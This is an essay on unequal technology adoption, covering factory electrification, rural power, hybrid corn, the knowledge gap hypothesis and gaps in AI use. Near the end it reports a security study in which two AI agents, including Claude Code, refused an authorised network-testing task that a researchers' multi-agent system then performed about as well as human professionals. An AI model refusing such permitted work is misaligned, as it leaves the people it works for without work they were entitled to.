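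Individual motors were also expensive. Together they often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the same machines as a group, because each had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. A firm whose steam engine and shafts still worked could reasonably wait until it needed a new building. Some waited a long time, and one shoe factory in Maine still used an electric motor to turn its line shafts in 1962.

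Electric motors supplied 25% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. Manufacturing output per hour of work rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital began to rise after falling for four decades. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the surge to a new way of organising factories around electric power. The surge came more than 35 years after the first factory motor, which fits this explanation, but national totals cannot separate the effect of electric drive from that of other changes in the 1920s.

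### Farms beyond the power lines

While factories were converting to electricity, most American farms had none. By 1930, nearly 90% of urban homes had electricity but only about 10% of farms did, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. Estimates that treat the United States as a single adopter, such as Comin and Mestieri's, cannot show gaps within the country.

Farms got electricity later than towns mainly because they cost more to reach. A mile of power line might pass 50 houses in a town but only three farms in the country, so each farm would have to pay for much more of the line. Private utilities had little incentive to serve them, and better technology did not reduce the distance between farms. The gap closed after the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration as part of the New Deal and spent years lending money to extend the network.

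Loans suited this problem because the main obstacle was a large upfront cost, which they let customers spread over many years. They would have helped much less if farmers had been unable to afford the electricity itself. The loans were probably not the only reason the gap closed, since some farms would have got electricity eventually as incomes rose and equipment became cheaper.

This gap was also easier to close than the one between old and new factories. A family can use electric light on the day the line reaches the house, without learning much or rearranging anything. A factory owner had to work out where to put the machines, and a loan for wiring would not have helped with that. Axios expects the AI divide to be harder to close than the electricity divide, partly because most people do not know what to do with AI even when it is free.

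### Phones without telephone wires

Late adopters sometimes skip a stage that earlier ones went through, which economists call leapfrogging. Many developing countries never built landline networks that reached most homes, and went almost directly to mobile phones. Fink and colleagues estimate that the average country uses landlines 28% as intensively as advanced economies do, and mobile phones 43% as intensively, so mobile phones have narrowed the gap but not closed it.

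Mobile networks avoid much of the problem that kept power lines away from farms, because one mast serves everyone within range and the company does not have to run a wire to each home. Once the mast is up, each extra customer costs little. Countries with few telephone lines also had less old equipment to protect, and could buy phones and network equipment that richer countries had already paid to develop. Prepaid credit let people without a bank account or a regular income pay for calls in small amounts.

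Fink and colleagues also estimate that developing economies' intensity of mobile network use is 110% of the advanced economies' level for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G, which they call compelling evidence of leapfrogging. They work at WIPO, the United Nations agency whose *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes a gap in intensity that first widened and is now narrowing.

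But the data for these three technologies count everyone who lives within range of a signal. Someone near a 4G mast who has no phone counts the same as someone who watches videos on a phone all day. The figures measure arrival more than depth of use, and the 43% figure for mobile phones is a better guide to how much people use them. The apparent reversal also depends on just three closely related inventions.

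Leapfrogging also lets people skip only the parts of the older system that the new technology doesn't need. A village can do without telephone wires, but its phones and masts still need power, and the average country's electricity use is only 46% of the advanced economies' level.

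## What decides who adopts first

People who live near each other can adopt the same technology many years apart. Hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed, left the experimental stage in about 1927, and almost every Iowa farm used it little more than ten years later. Yet Ryan and Gross reported in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities* that some Iowa farmers began planting it at least ten years before others.

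Researchers have explained such differences in at least five ways.

| What decides | Who should adopt first | What should help everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Expected profit | People with the most to gain | A better or cheaper product |
| Information from peers | People who know successful users | Seeing someone nearby succeed |
| Prior knowledge | People with related skills | Education and practice |
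| Money and tolerance of risk | People who can afford a failure | Credit, guarantees and free trials |
| The organisation around the user | People whose employers support it | Changes in management |

The factors that decide who adopts first are hard to separate because the same people often have several advantages. The owner of a large farm, for example, may have more to gain from a new seed, more schooling, and more money to risk.

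### Salesmen and neighbours

Switching to hybrid corn was a bigger commitment than trying a new variety usually is, because farmers had to buy new seed every year. Breeders make hybrid seed by crossing inbred lines, and seed saved from a hybrid crop yielded much less when replanted. Before hybrids, many farmers selected seed from their own fields and took pride in the skill (Sutch 2008, *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*).

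In the summer of 1941, the sociologist Bryce Ryan and a research assistant, Neal Gross, interviewed 345 Iowa farmers about hybrid seed, according to Tuck School of Business' *Who You Know and How You Shop*. They reported in 1943 that farmers had most often first heard of the seed from salesmen, but that mainly neighbours had persuaded them to try it.

Rural sociologists later found a similar pattern for other farm practices. *How Farm People Accept New Ideas* (Iowa State College Agricultural Extension Service, 1955) summarizes their work. It reports that newspapers, radio and salesmen were good at making farmers aware of something new, but farmers deciding whether it would work on their own land usually asked neighbours and friends, partly because they suspected other sources of having commercial motives. Most Iowa farmers knew about hybrid corn long before they used it, with an average of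 seven years between hearing of it and adopting it.

Money also affected how early farmers adopted new practices. Those who strongly valued staying out of debt adopted later, and young farmers were often keen but lacked capital, land or the freedom to decide. In Everett Rogers's profiles of Iowa farmers, reproduced in *The Diffusion Paradigm*, innovators had larger farms than average and enough spare capital to take calculated risks, while laggards had the smallest farms and the least capital.

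### Profit and the supply of seed

The economist Zvi Griliches asked why some places adopted hybrid corn before others. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted a logistic curve to adoption in each state and crop-reporting district, which reduced the differences between them to a starting date, a speed and a ceiling. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he explained all three mainly by profit.

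When farmers started planting hybrid corn depended on whether they could buy suitable seed. Hybrid corn was a method of breeding that breeders had to repeat for each locality's climate, pests and growing season. Parts of Iowa and Illinois had hybrids on 10% of their corn acreage by 1936, but parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach that share until after 1948. The order in which districts reached 10% was almost the same as the order in which hybrids first clearly beat older varieties in local yield tests, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Southern farmers were late largely because few good hybrids for the South existed before the mid-1940s. Seed companies had gone first to where farmers grew the most corn, and most public research stations in the South had produced little of use.

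Once good seed was available, the speed of adoption depended on how much farmers gained from it. Griliches put the yield advantage of hybrids at 15% to 20% almost everywhere, so they added more bushels per acre on better land. A 15% gain is 7.5 bushels on an acre that yields 50, but only 3 bushels on one that yields 20. Hybrids went from 12% of the acreage to 88% in about four years in the fastest districts, while the same change took eight years or more in slow ones. Griliches argued that larger gains sped up adoption partly because farmers need fewer harvests to notice them.

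The levels at which adoption stopped rising followed the same pattern. By 1959 nearly all corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but the share had levelled off at 30% to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where hybrid seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land.

Griliches also tried measures that sociologists favoured, such as indexes of living standards, and found that they did not explain why some states adopted faster. He thought that differences in personality and background largely cancel out across a whole state, though they may decide which farmer in a township adopts first. On this view, he and the sociologists were answering different questions. But the effects of profit and poverty were also hard to separate in the data, because poor farmers tended to live on poor corn land. The best evidence that profit drove adoption comes from exceptions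 such as western Kansas, where farmers were slow to adopt but not especially poor.

Griliches found that hybrid corn was worth most to the regions that were already doing well, that companies supplied those regions first, and that farmers there switched faster. He concluded that if many innovations follow this pattern, technical progress will tend to widen regional gaps in income.

### Whether the early seed paid

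Sutch disputes that hybrid seed was clearly profitable when Iowa farmers began buying it. In the state's field trials from 1926 to 1933, hybrids yielded 9.3% more than older varieties on average, and only 7% more in the district that adopted them first. For a typical farmer that meant less than four extra bushels an acre, and for an expert perhaps six. But seed cost about $3 an acre, so at the 1932 corn price of 32 cents a bushel, a farmer needed about nine extra bushels an acre to cover it.

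Sutch credits salesmanship for much of the early adoption of hybrid corn. Henry A. Wallace founded the leading seed company and promoted hybrids in a farm magazine he edited. He became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933 while keeping a financial interest in the company. Its salesmen gave some farmers free seed for half their land and took half of the extra crop as payment, which moved the risk from the farmer to the company. They usually made the offer to one farmer on each lane and relied on the neighbors to watch.

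Droughts then struck in 1934 and 1936. In much of Iowa in 1936, hybrid corn yielded about twice as much as other corn on the same farm, according to the president of one seed company. Hybrids' share of Iowa's corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points the following year.

Sutch's calculation depends heavily on the price of corn. At the late-1920s price of 80 cents a bushel, fewer than four extra bushels would have covered $3 of seed, although hybrid seed was far more expensive when it first went on sale. Even if Sutch is right about Iowa before 1937, Alabama still had little suitable seed. The two accounts fit together reasonably well if profit explains which regions switched and how fast, while marketing and seeing a neighbour's crop survive explain how adoption started.

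### Learning from neighbours, or just living near them

Ryan and Gross relied on farmers' memories of decisions that were sometimes more than ten years old. Neighbours may also adopt together without learning from each other, because they have the same soil, weather and seed salesman.

Conley and Udry (2010), in *Learning about a New Technology*, studied farmers in southern Ghana who were starting to grow pineapples for export and did not yet know how much fertiliser to use. They asked each farmer whom he or she went to for advice, which let them distinguish those contacts from people who merely farmed nearby. Farmers moved their fertiliser use towards that of contacts who had just earned surprisingly high profits, and beginners responded most. Conley and Udry found no such effect for maize and cassava, which local farmers already knew how to grow. If shared weather or soil had caused the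 pattern, it would probably have appeared for those crops too.

The study is mainly about how people use a technology they have already adopted, so it is better evidence about intensity of use than about first adoption. It also suggests how gaps could persist, since farmers who know no successful growers have nobody to copy.

### Why an early start helps with the next technology

Absorptive capacity is the ability to recognise, learn and apply new knowledge from outside, and it builds on earlier knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) introduced the term in *Absorptive Capacity* and argued that firms develop this ability partly as a by-product of their own research. For instance, a firm that employs chemists to improve its own dyes will find it easier to understand a rival's new dye.

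An early advantage is cumulative because what a firm learns now makes the next thing easier to learn and helps the firm judge which new developments are worth pursuing. Cohen and Levinthal thought that a firm that failed to invest early in a fast-moving field could permanently exclude itself, because it would know too little to see what it was missing and so would have no reason to start investing later.

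Nelson and Phelps's model limits how far fast followers can get ahead of slow ones, but that limit rises if using one technology makes the fast group quicker to learn the next.

But old knowledge helps only while it stays relevant. Farmers had little use for their skill at selecting seed corn once they bought hybrids, and factory owners who knew steam power well often put electric motors into layouts designed for steam. An early start with one technology may even slow people down when the next one works quite differently.

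### When late adopters have no choice

In *Farm Prices* (1958), the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane argued that the first farmers to adopt a new technique earn more because they produce more, or produce at lower cost, while the market price stays the same. As others follow, total output rises. People do not eat much more when food gets cheaper, so the price has to fall a long way before they buy the extra crop. Most of the benefit then goes to consumers, and farmers have to look for the next improvement, a cycle Cochrane called a treadmill.

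Suppose each farm grows 100 bushels, sells them for $1 each and has costs of $90. A new seed adds 10 bushels and costs an extra $3. Suppose also that a 5% rise in total output lowers the price by about 7%.

| Farmers who have switched | Price per bushel | Profit with new seed | Profit with old seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | $1.00 | $17.00 | $10.00 |
| Half | $0.93 | $9.30 | $3.00 |
| Nearly all | $0.86 | $1.60 | loss of $4.00 |

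Switching is worth about $6 or $7 to each farmer at every stage. But the first farmers to switch earn $7 more than their old profit, while the last only turn a loss into a profit of $1.60. A farmer could sensibly wait for proof that the seed worked and still miss nearly all the gains. Late adopters do much better where demand grows quickly as prices fall.

Competition for a fixed number of places can have a similar effect without any fall in price. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of academic publishing in which researchers use AI to submit more papers. Early adopters gain at first, but acceptance rates then fall for everyone, and junior academics at less prestigious institutions lose most.

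### Leading firms and the rest

In many industries, large numbers of firms stay open far behind the leaders, even though the treadmill should push them either to catch up or to close. Economists working with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, measured this gap in *The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2016). They defined frontier firms as the most productive 5% in each industry across all the countries in their data. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by 2.8% a year at frontier firms and 0.6% at other firms. In services, the figures were 3.6% and 0.4%.

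At those rates, the frontier's relative lead grew by about 30% in manufacturing and 46% in services over the 12 years. The firms in the top 5% change from year to year, so these figures compare two groups and do not track particular firms.

Andrews and colleagues suggested that the gap between leading firms and others grew because digital technology lets the best firms serve a larger share of the world market, and because catching up may increasingly require skills and ways of working that are hard to copy. Weak competition also seems to matter, since the gap grew more in service industries where governments had done less to open markets. Some of the gap could reflect higher prices at leading firms instead of better methods, but the gap remained after Andrews and colleagues adjusted for this.

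Their company database covers small and young firms poorly, so the size of the gap is uncertain. *Laggard Firms, Technology Diffusion and Its Structural and Policy Determinants*, a later OECD paper by Berlingieri and colleagues (2020), used official records and found a more mixed picture. Firms further behind tended to grow faster, as Nelson and Phelps would predict, but caught up more slowly in industries that relied heavily on digital technology or skilled workers. This pattern fits the absorptive capacity explanation well but doesn't rule out the others.

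### Employers and the use of AI

Output per hour rose by 88% in the United States between 1995 and 2025 but by only 30% in the euro area. Earlier research linked part of the difference to American firms' faster and better use of computers. Bick, Blandin and colleagues asked whether the same thing is happening with AI in *Mind the Gap* (2026). In surveys from early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% across six European countries. Price probably doesn't explain the gap, because ChatGPT subscriptions cost about the same in both places and free versions are available everywhere.

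Bick and colleagues estimated how AI use among American workers varied with age, education, sex, occupation, industry and firm size. They then calculated how much of the gap in AI use between America and Europe would remain if Europe had the American mix of people and jobs. In pooled surveys from 2025 and 2026, the mix accounted for 6.1 percentage points of an average gap of 10.9, or about 55%. Jobs, industries and firm sizes explained about twice as much of the gap as demographics did. The mix explained the whole gap in Sweden and none of it in Britain.

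Much of the rest seems to depend on employers. Among workers who had neither AI training nor AI tools from their employer, 47% used AI if the employer encouraged it and 10% if not. Tools without encouragement or training were associated with a smaller increase, from 10% to 21%. In the United States, 42% of employees had both encouragement and tools from their employer, compared with 17% in France and 16% in Italy. When Bick and colleagues added encouragement to their calculation, it accounted for more than 95% of the gap in five of the six European countries.

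That result probably overstates how much encouragement can do. Employers have more reason to encourage AI use where AI is useful, and workers who already use it may be more likely to notice or remember being encouraged. Bick and colleagues say their evidence is correlational. A manager who started encouraging AI use in a firm with little need for it would be unlikely to raise adoption from 10% to 47%.

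Training did not predict adoption once Bick and colleagues controlled for encouragement and tools. They recorded only whether an employer provided training, so a good course might still help. Performance-based pay and promotion were also associated with higher AI use, but not after the researchers controlled for encouragement, tools and training. This suggests that well-managed firms raise adoption mostly by encouraging workers to use AI and paying for the tools, and less by rewarding results and leaving workers to find the tools themselves.

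Employer encouragement may also affect which workers adopt. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed Danish workers in occupations where chatbots are likely to be useful. About 83% had used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% where they did not. The gap between men and women was 5 percentage points with encouragement and 12 without it.

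## Unequal knowledge of what a new technology can do

Most Iowa farmers knew about hybrid corn for years before they planted it, but on many other subjects people differ widely in what they know. *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (Tichenor, Donohue and Olien, 1970) proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis, which holds that as mass media put more information about a subject into a society, people of higher socioeconomic status tend to acquire it faster than people of lower status, so the gap in knowledge between them tends to grow. The paper used education as its measure of status.

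The hypothesis is that less educated people's knowledge grows less than other people's, not that it stays the same or shrinks. Suppose graduates' average score on a quiz about a new technology rises from 40 to 60, while everyone else's rises from 20 to 30. Both groups have learned something, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 30. Graduates still score twice as high as everyone else, but Tichenor and colleagues looked at differences and correlations, not ratios.

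They limited the claim to science and public affairs news of general interest. It need not apply to stock prices, sport or gardening, which have their own audiences. They also assumed that people did not, during a study, forget what they had learned, and that coverage had not reached the point where more of it taught people little.

Tichenor and colleagues gave five reasons why the gap should grow. Educated people usually read better. They also know more already, which helps them notice and follow a new subject, much as absorptive capacity helps a firm. They have more people to discuss the news with, and they seek out more of it. Finally, most science news appeared in newspapers and magazines, whose editors wrote for educated readers and dropped a story once it stopped being new. Advertisers, by contrast, constantly repeat their messages, which helps people less familiar with a subject learn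 it.

### Moon landings, a newspaper strike and science articles

Tichenor and colleagues drew on four kinds of data. The first came from a study of how news of two events in 1964 spread, the resignation of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and a scandal involving Walter Jenkins, an aide to the American president. People with more education heard sooner, and the gap in awareness widened over two days, although the researchers had expected such major news to reduce differences between social groups.

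The second kind of data came from opinion polls and covered a much longer period. In 1949, fewer than 20% of college-educated Americans believed that people would reach the moon in the foreseeable future. By 1965 more than 80% did, compared with 38% of those with only a grade-school education. The gap between the two groups grew from less than 20 percentage points to more than 42. But the polls did not measure how much news anyone had seen, and the college-educated group became younger over those 16 years. Tichenor and colleagues counted the belief as knowledge, although in 1949 it was a forecast.

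If news widens the knowledge gap between more and less educated people, the gap should shrink when newspapers stop publishing. In 1959 Merrill Samuelson gave an 11-question test on current events in a town whose newspapers had been on strike for a week, and in a nearby town that still had its paper. College-educated people outscored those with a high-school education by 1.08 points in the town with a newspaper and by 0.44 in the town without one. This is weak evidence, because the strike town was larger, more industrial and poorer, and nobody had tested either town before the strike.

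The fourth source was a 1968 experiment in Minneapolis and St Paul. Interviewers asked 600 people to read two science articles each and then say what they remembered. The experts quoted in the articles judged whether the answers were accurate. Tichenor and colleagues compared topics that had often been on local front pages with topics that had not. The table gives the correlation between education and understanding, where zero would mean the two were unrelated.

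| Articles | Heavily covered topics | Less covered topics |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and biology, read first | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Medicine and biology, read second | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Social science, read first | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Social science, read second | 0.28 | 0.12 |

All four differences are in the predicted direction, but each correlation comes from only about 100 readers. Even the largest difference, 0.28 against 0.12, would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if earlier coverage had no effect.

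The moon polls ended four years before the first moon landing. Tichenor and colleagues assumed that after the landing almost everyone accepted that people could reach the moon. The wide gap of 1965 may therefore have been temporary, as when two groups follow the same S-curve a few years apart. But Tichenor and colleagues thought the moon landing was an exception, because newspapers usually stop covering a subject before less educated people catch up, especially in science, where each new finding displaces the last. They had more hope for television, because viewing depended less on education.

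### Motives and ceilings

Ettema and Kline (1977), in *Deficits, Differences, and Ceilings*, suggested that less educated people may fall behind because they have less reason to learn about the subjects researchers ask about, and doubted that they are worse at learning. On this view, gaps open between people who want or can use the information and everyone else, whatever their schooling. For example, an Iowa farmer who left school at 14 had much more reason to learn about hybrid corn than a lawyer in Des Moines did.

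Ettema and Kline also argued that gaps close when the better informed reach a ceiling. Some subjects offer little to learn. For example, someone who knows that people have walked on the moon has nothing more to learn about whether it is possible. In other cases, the coverage limits what people can learn, because every article repeats the same few facts and occasional readers eventually learn them too. People may also decide that they know enough. But an easy test can create the appearance of a ceiling, because everyone gets full marks even though some understand far more than others.

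Nearly everyone could learn a single fact about AI, such as that a chatbot can write an email, and would then have nothing more to learn about it. But what the best AI can do keeps changing, so people who follow the subject closely can keep learning. Motivation also helps less here than it did with corn. A farmer could see a neighbour's crop, but an accountant who thinks of AI as a way to polish emails has little reason to find out whether it can now do a week of bookkeeping. Cohen and Levinthal described the same trap for firms.

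### Later evidence on education and knowledge

Hwang and Jeong (2009) combined 46 studies in *Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis* and found an average correlation of 0.28 between education and knowledge. Education therefore accounted for about 8% of the variation in what people knew. The gap was no larger for heavily publicised subjects, and it did not grow over time, although the hypothesis predicts that it should.

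Lind and Boomgaarden's *What we do and don't know* (2019) reviewed research published between 1966 and 2018 and found that more media information widens the knowledge gap. Television kept the gap about the same, as Tichenor and colleagues had partly expected, while print and especially online media seemed to widen it. This may be partly because online readers choose more of what they see. The two reviews agree that educated people know more, so that is fairly secure, but whether publicity widens the gap is less certain.

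Lind and Boomgaarden also found that the link between education and knowledge held only for subjects that were not politically contested. On contested subjects, people's beliefs may depend more on political loyalties than on schooling. Education might therefore help predict who knows that AI can write working code, but be a poor guide to what people believe about its effect on jobs.

For these studies, researchers also need to know what news people have seen, which Tichenor and colleagues mostly had to infer. *Tracing Knowledge Gaps* (2025) uses digital trace data, the records of people's online activity, to examine how education influences both knowledge and exposure to news.

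### Judging AI by a free version

Karpathy's observation about ChatGPT's voice mode was part of a longer argument, reproduced on Thread Reader, about why people disagree over AI. He wrote in April 2026 that many people had tried the free version of ChatGPT sometime in the previous year and let it shape their views too much, without seeing the latest coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

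Karpathy argued that someone who paid $200 a month for AI but used it only for searching, writing or advice would miss most of the recent progress. The people most impressed by AI paid for the best models and used them professionally for programming, mathematics or research. They had watched agents finish programming work that would normally take days or weeks. Karpathy thought that these users and the people who laughed at chatbots' mistakes were talking past each other.

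This differs from the gap that Tichenor and colleagues described, because both groups judge from experience and need not differ in education. A surgeon might know only the free chatbot, while a programmer who never went to university runs agents all day. More news coverage may not do much to narrow this gap between the groups, because someone who has just watched a chatbot get a simple question wrong has some reason to doubt an article about how capable it is.

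Direct experience may work better. OpenClaw, an agent that people used for managing calendars, writing emails and shopping online, attracted a lot of attention in early 2026. Someone suggested to Karpathy that it did so because it gave many non-technical people their first experience of the latest agents.

In October, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *AI #190*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, that AI's writing once again lagged behind its mathematics. He doubted that the main reason was developers' neglect, which Karpathy had partly blamed, because better writing would be worth a great deal. He wondered whether most users liked the prose they were getting.

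### A rough count of who has seen what

In October 2026 Karpathy returned to the subject and divided the world's population into four groups. Business Today and IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* give the estimates.

| Experience of AI | Estimated number | Share of 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | about 6 billion | 3 in 4 |
| Casual use, often of free chatbots | 1 to 2 billion | between 1 in 8 and 1 in 4 |
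| Professional use of frontier models, mainly for programming and mathematics | about 20 million | 1 in 400 |
| Access to developers' internal systems | about 5,000 | 1 in 1.6 million |

These are rough guesses, and IlSoftware.it describes them as deliberately approximate. The larger numbers are at least plausible. *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), cites Microsoft's estimate that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. That is about a billion people, at the bottom of Karpathy's range for casual users, so the number with almost no experience may be closer to seven billion than six. The figure of 20 million professionals is also consistent with the more than 50 million paying ChatGPT subscribers that Axios reported in July. The 5,000 is much harder to check, because only the developers know how many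 people use their unreleased systems.

The groups differ in access as well as knowledge. A casual user could learn a lot about frontier models in a weekend by paying for one and giving it a hard task, but could not get access to a developer's internal system. Some of the six billion have probably also encountered AI without noticing it, for instance in search summaries or customer service.

### Clark's parallel world

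In December 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *Import AI 438* that by the following summer many people who worked with frontier AI would feel they lived in a "parallel world" to everyone else. Clark was looking after a newborn baby and had little time to think about AI. Walking around town, Clark saw no drones or delivery robots, and online there were mostly the usual jokes and photographs. In a spare moment, Clark asked Claude Code to build a predator-prey simulation. Claude Code finished in about five minutes, whereas a similar program had taken Clark several weeks to write a decade earlier.

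Clark thought most people would not have this kind of experience because it requires curiosity, affordable access to a powerful system, free time and the skill to turn a question into a task for AI. If half the population met each condition, and the conditions were unrelated, only one person in 16 would meet all four. The conditions probably overlap, because someone with money can buy both a subscription and some free time. The true share would be higher, but the people in it would already have other advantages.

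The skill required may be falling. Mowshowitz describes a user known as Pliny who asked Anthropic's Opus 5.5, in a badly misspelt request, to spend every day attempting unsolved ciphers and mathematical problems. By the second morning it had solved two cipher challenges nobody else had solved, and the person who set them confirmed the answers. Pliny didn't have to word the request carefully, but did need a $200 subscription and, like Liam Price with the Erdős problem, had to think the request was worth making.

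Clark's prediction was about how people would feel, so the testimony of people who work with AI is reasonable evidence for it. Karpathy said in March that a "normal person" did not realise how dramatically programming had changed, according to Mint's *OpenAI co-founder says he is in a 'state of psychosis'*. In July Axios described a similar divide between Americans who felt AI was a revolution and those who saw it as a smarter search bar. These accounts do not show how common the feeling is, or whether the people who have it are right about AI.

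### Approval is not knowledge

Surveys often ask what people think of AI, but the answers reveal little about whether they know what it can do. Axios cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 16% expected it to benefit society over the next 20 years. Someone could give either answer after years of using coding agents or after reading a single headline. Axios' *The three realities of AI* describes "resisters" who understand AI, think they know where it is heading and want no part of it. A survey of attitudes could easily group them with people who dismiss AI because they have seen only its mistakes.

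Pew came closer to measuring knowledge in December 2022, when it asked American adults to recognise uses of AI in everyday life, such as spam filters and product recommendations. About 30% identified all six examples, and people with more education did better. This fits the first part of the knowledge gap hypothesis, but a single survey cannot show whether the gap is growing. Recognising where AI is used is also different from knowing what it can do, such as that an agent can work on a code base for an hour.

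A better survey would ask people whether publicly available AI can do specific tasks, including some it cannot do, so that it could detect both overestimates and underestimates. Researchers could also ask each person to name the hardest task they think AI can do, then look up when a public model first did it. The time since that date would measure how far the person's knowledge of AI lags. Repeating the survey after major AI news would test whether publicity widens the knowledge gap between more and less educated people.

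### Whether heavy users overestimate AI

The people most impressed by AI could also be the ones who are mistaken. They tend to work in the fields where it is strongest, and many have jobs or investments that depend on its success. IlSoftware.it argues that people can underestimate a model if they judge it by a few generic questions, and overestimate its reliability if they judge it only by mathematics benchmarks. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with developers' own work suggests that such overestimates are common, since the tasks agents could reliably complete were much shorter than the benchmarks implied.

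Karpathy has been on both sides of this disagreement. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he complained of over-prediction in the industry. According to Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy used coding agents daily and found them extremely impressive, but thought it would take about a decade before they could work like an employee. Fortune (2025) quotes him calling the industry's output "slop". By December he was writing about 20% of his own code, down from about 80%, and delegating the rest to agents. On 26 December he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

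Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026, so he had an obvious stake in AI's success by the time of the October estimates. But his opinion of coding agents had changed five months before he took the job, so the stake doesn't explain the change well. The change also illustrates how quickly knowledge of AI goes out of date. Karpathy was an expert who used the tools every day, yet his account of working with them was badly outdated within about two months.

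People with a stake in AI differ in how optimistic they are about it. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* reports that 58% of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. Most people would find that expectation remarkable, but about two in five staff did not share it. Mowshowitz, who does not work there, thought more than 95% should have.

Heavy users are probably most reliable about what AI has done in their own work, where they can check the results. They are much less reliable about other people's jobs, where the tasks may be harder to check and the models weaker. A programmer's report that an agent rebuilt a large piece of software is good evidence of what AI can do in programming, but it is little evidence of whether AI could run a primary school classroom.

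Experts can also underestimate AI, even in their own field. Clark describes a test in which researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon University and the company Gray Swan AI had AI agents and ten security professionals look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. Two of the existing agents, including Claude Code, refused the task and a third got stuck early, so all three found nothing. The researchers' own software, ARTEMIS, organised existing models into a team with a supervisor and specialised sub-agents, and the team performed about as well as the professionals. Clark calls this a capability overhang, meaning that existing AI systems could do more than people were getting them to. A security expert who had tried only the three agents that failed could reasonably have concluded that AI was no use for the job.

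## The digital divide in access, skills and outcomes

Researchers studying the spread of the internet first asked who had a connection, then what people could do with it, and later what they gained from it. In 1995 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, published *Falling Through the Net*, a survey of the "have nots" in rural and urban America. Many later studies compared access by income, education, race, age, gender and place. Inequality in access is called the first-level digital divide.

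The second level is inequality in skills and kinds of use. The sociologist Eszter Hargittai (2002), in *Second-Level Digital Divide*, argued that counting internet users would reveal less and less as most Americans came online, because users differed so much in what they could do online. The third level is inequality in the benefits people get from being online, such as a better job. Feng, Zhang and Lin (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Sociodemographic Factors on Social Media Adoption*, link this level to Alexander van Deursen and Ellen Helsper's 2015 work on "tangible outcomes". The term "third level" may be older, since Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, trace it to a 2011 paper by Wei and colleagues.

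### Who is online

About 15% of the world's people used the internet in 2005. The share passed 25% in 2009 and 50% in 2019, according to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo supera por* (2026). ITU (2026), the UN's agency for digital technologies, now estimates the share at 76%, or 6.3 billion people, which leaves about 2 billion offline. Some gaps in access are now small, but the gap between rich and poor countries is still very large.

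| Groups compared | Share online in 2026 | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 79% and 74% | 5 points | 1.07 |
| People aged 15 to 24 and everyone else | 86% and 74% | 12 points | 1.16 |
| Urban and rural residents | 82% and 63% | 19 points | 1.3 |
| High-income and low-income countries | 93% and 32% | 61 points | 2.9 |

Low-income countries are now roughly where the world as a whole was in the early 2010s.

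Lack of network coverage no longer explains most of the gap. About 97% of people live within reach of a 3G network or better, so at least seven in eight of those offline could connect if they had a device, enough money and a reason to do so. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan costs 6.1% of average income per person, about three times the 2% that ITU considers affordable. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone.

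Counting people as online or offline also hides differences in connection quality. 5G networks cover 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. The average mobile broadband subscription carries 20 gigabytes of data a month in high-income countries and 3.4 in low-income ones.

### Watching people search the web

In the summer and autumn of 2001, Hargittai recruited a random sample of 54 web users from the suburbs of a New Jersey county and watched each of them use a computer on a university campus. She asked them to find local cultural events, music they could listen to, tax forms, art by children, and a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion, all online. She set no time limit and gave no help, but sat behind them and recorded the screen. Because everyone had the same tasks, the results depended much more on skill than on what people usually liked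 doing.

Half of the participants completed all five tasks, and ten people completed three or fewer. About 94% found music and 94% found tax forms, but only 61% found the comparison of candidates. Even among those who completed all five tasks, total times ranged from two and a half to 30 minutes.

People in their twenties spent an average of 8 minutes on the five tasks, compared with 19 for people in their fifties. Men and women did about equally well. People who had been online for two years or less completed 3.2 tasks on average, while more experienced users completed about 4.5. But the newcomers were on average more than ten years older, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from experience.

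The number of tasks completed did not rise steadily with education. People with graduate degrees completed an average of 4.5 tasks and people with only a bachelor's degree completed 3.8, but people with no degree did as well as those with graduate degrees. Some of the people with no degree were students, who use the web a lot, and excluding them lowers that group's average to 4.1. The study is good evidence that users differ widely in skill, but because each group was so small, it is weak evidence about why. It probably also understates the differences among Americans as a whole, because the sample was unusually well educated and left out the county's poorest neighbourhoods.

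Later research found similar differences in skill within single age groups. *From Internet Access to Internet Skills*, by Hargittai, Piper and Morris, found considerable differences among older Americans. *Digital Na(t)ives?* found that young adults differed too, even after accounting for their access and experience, although people often assume that anyone who grew up with the internet is good at using it.

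### Motivation, access, skills and use
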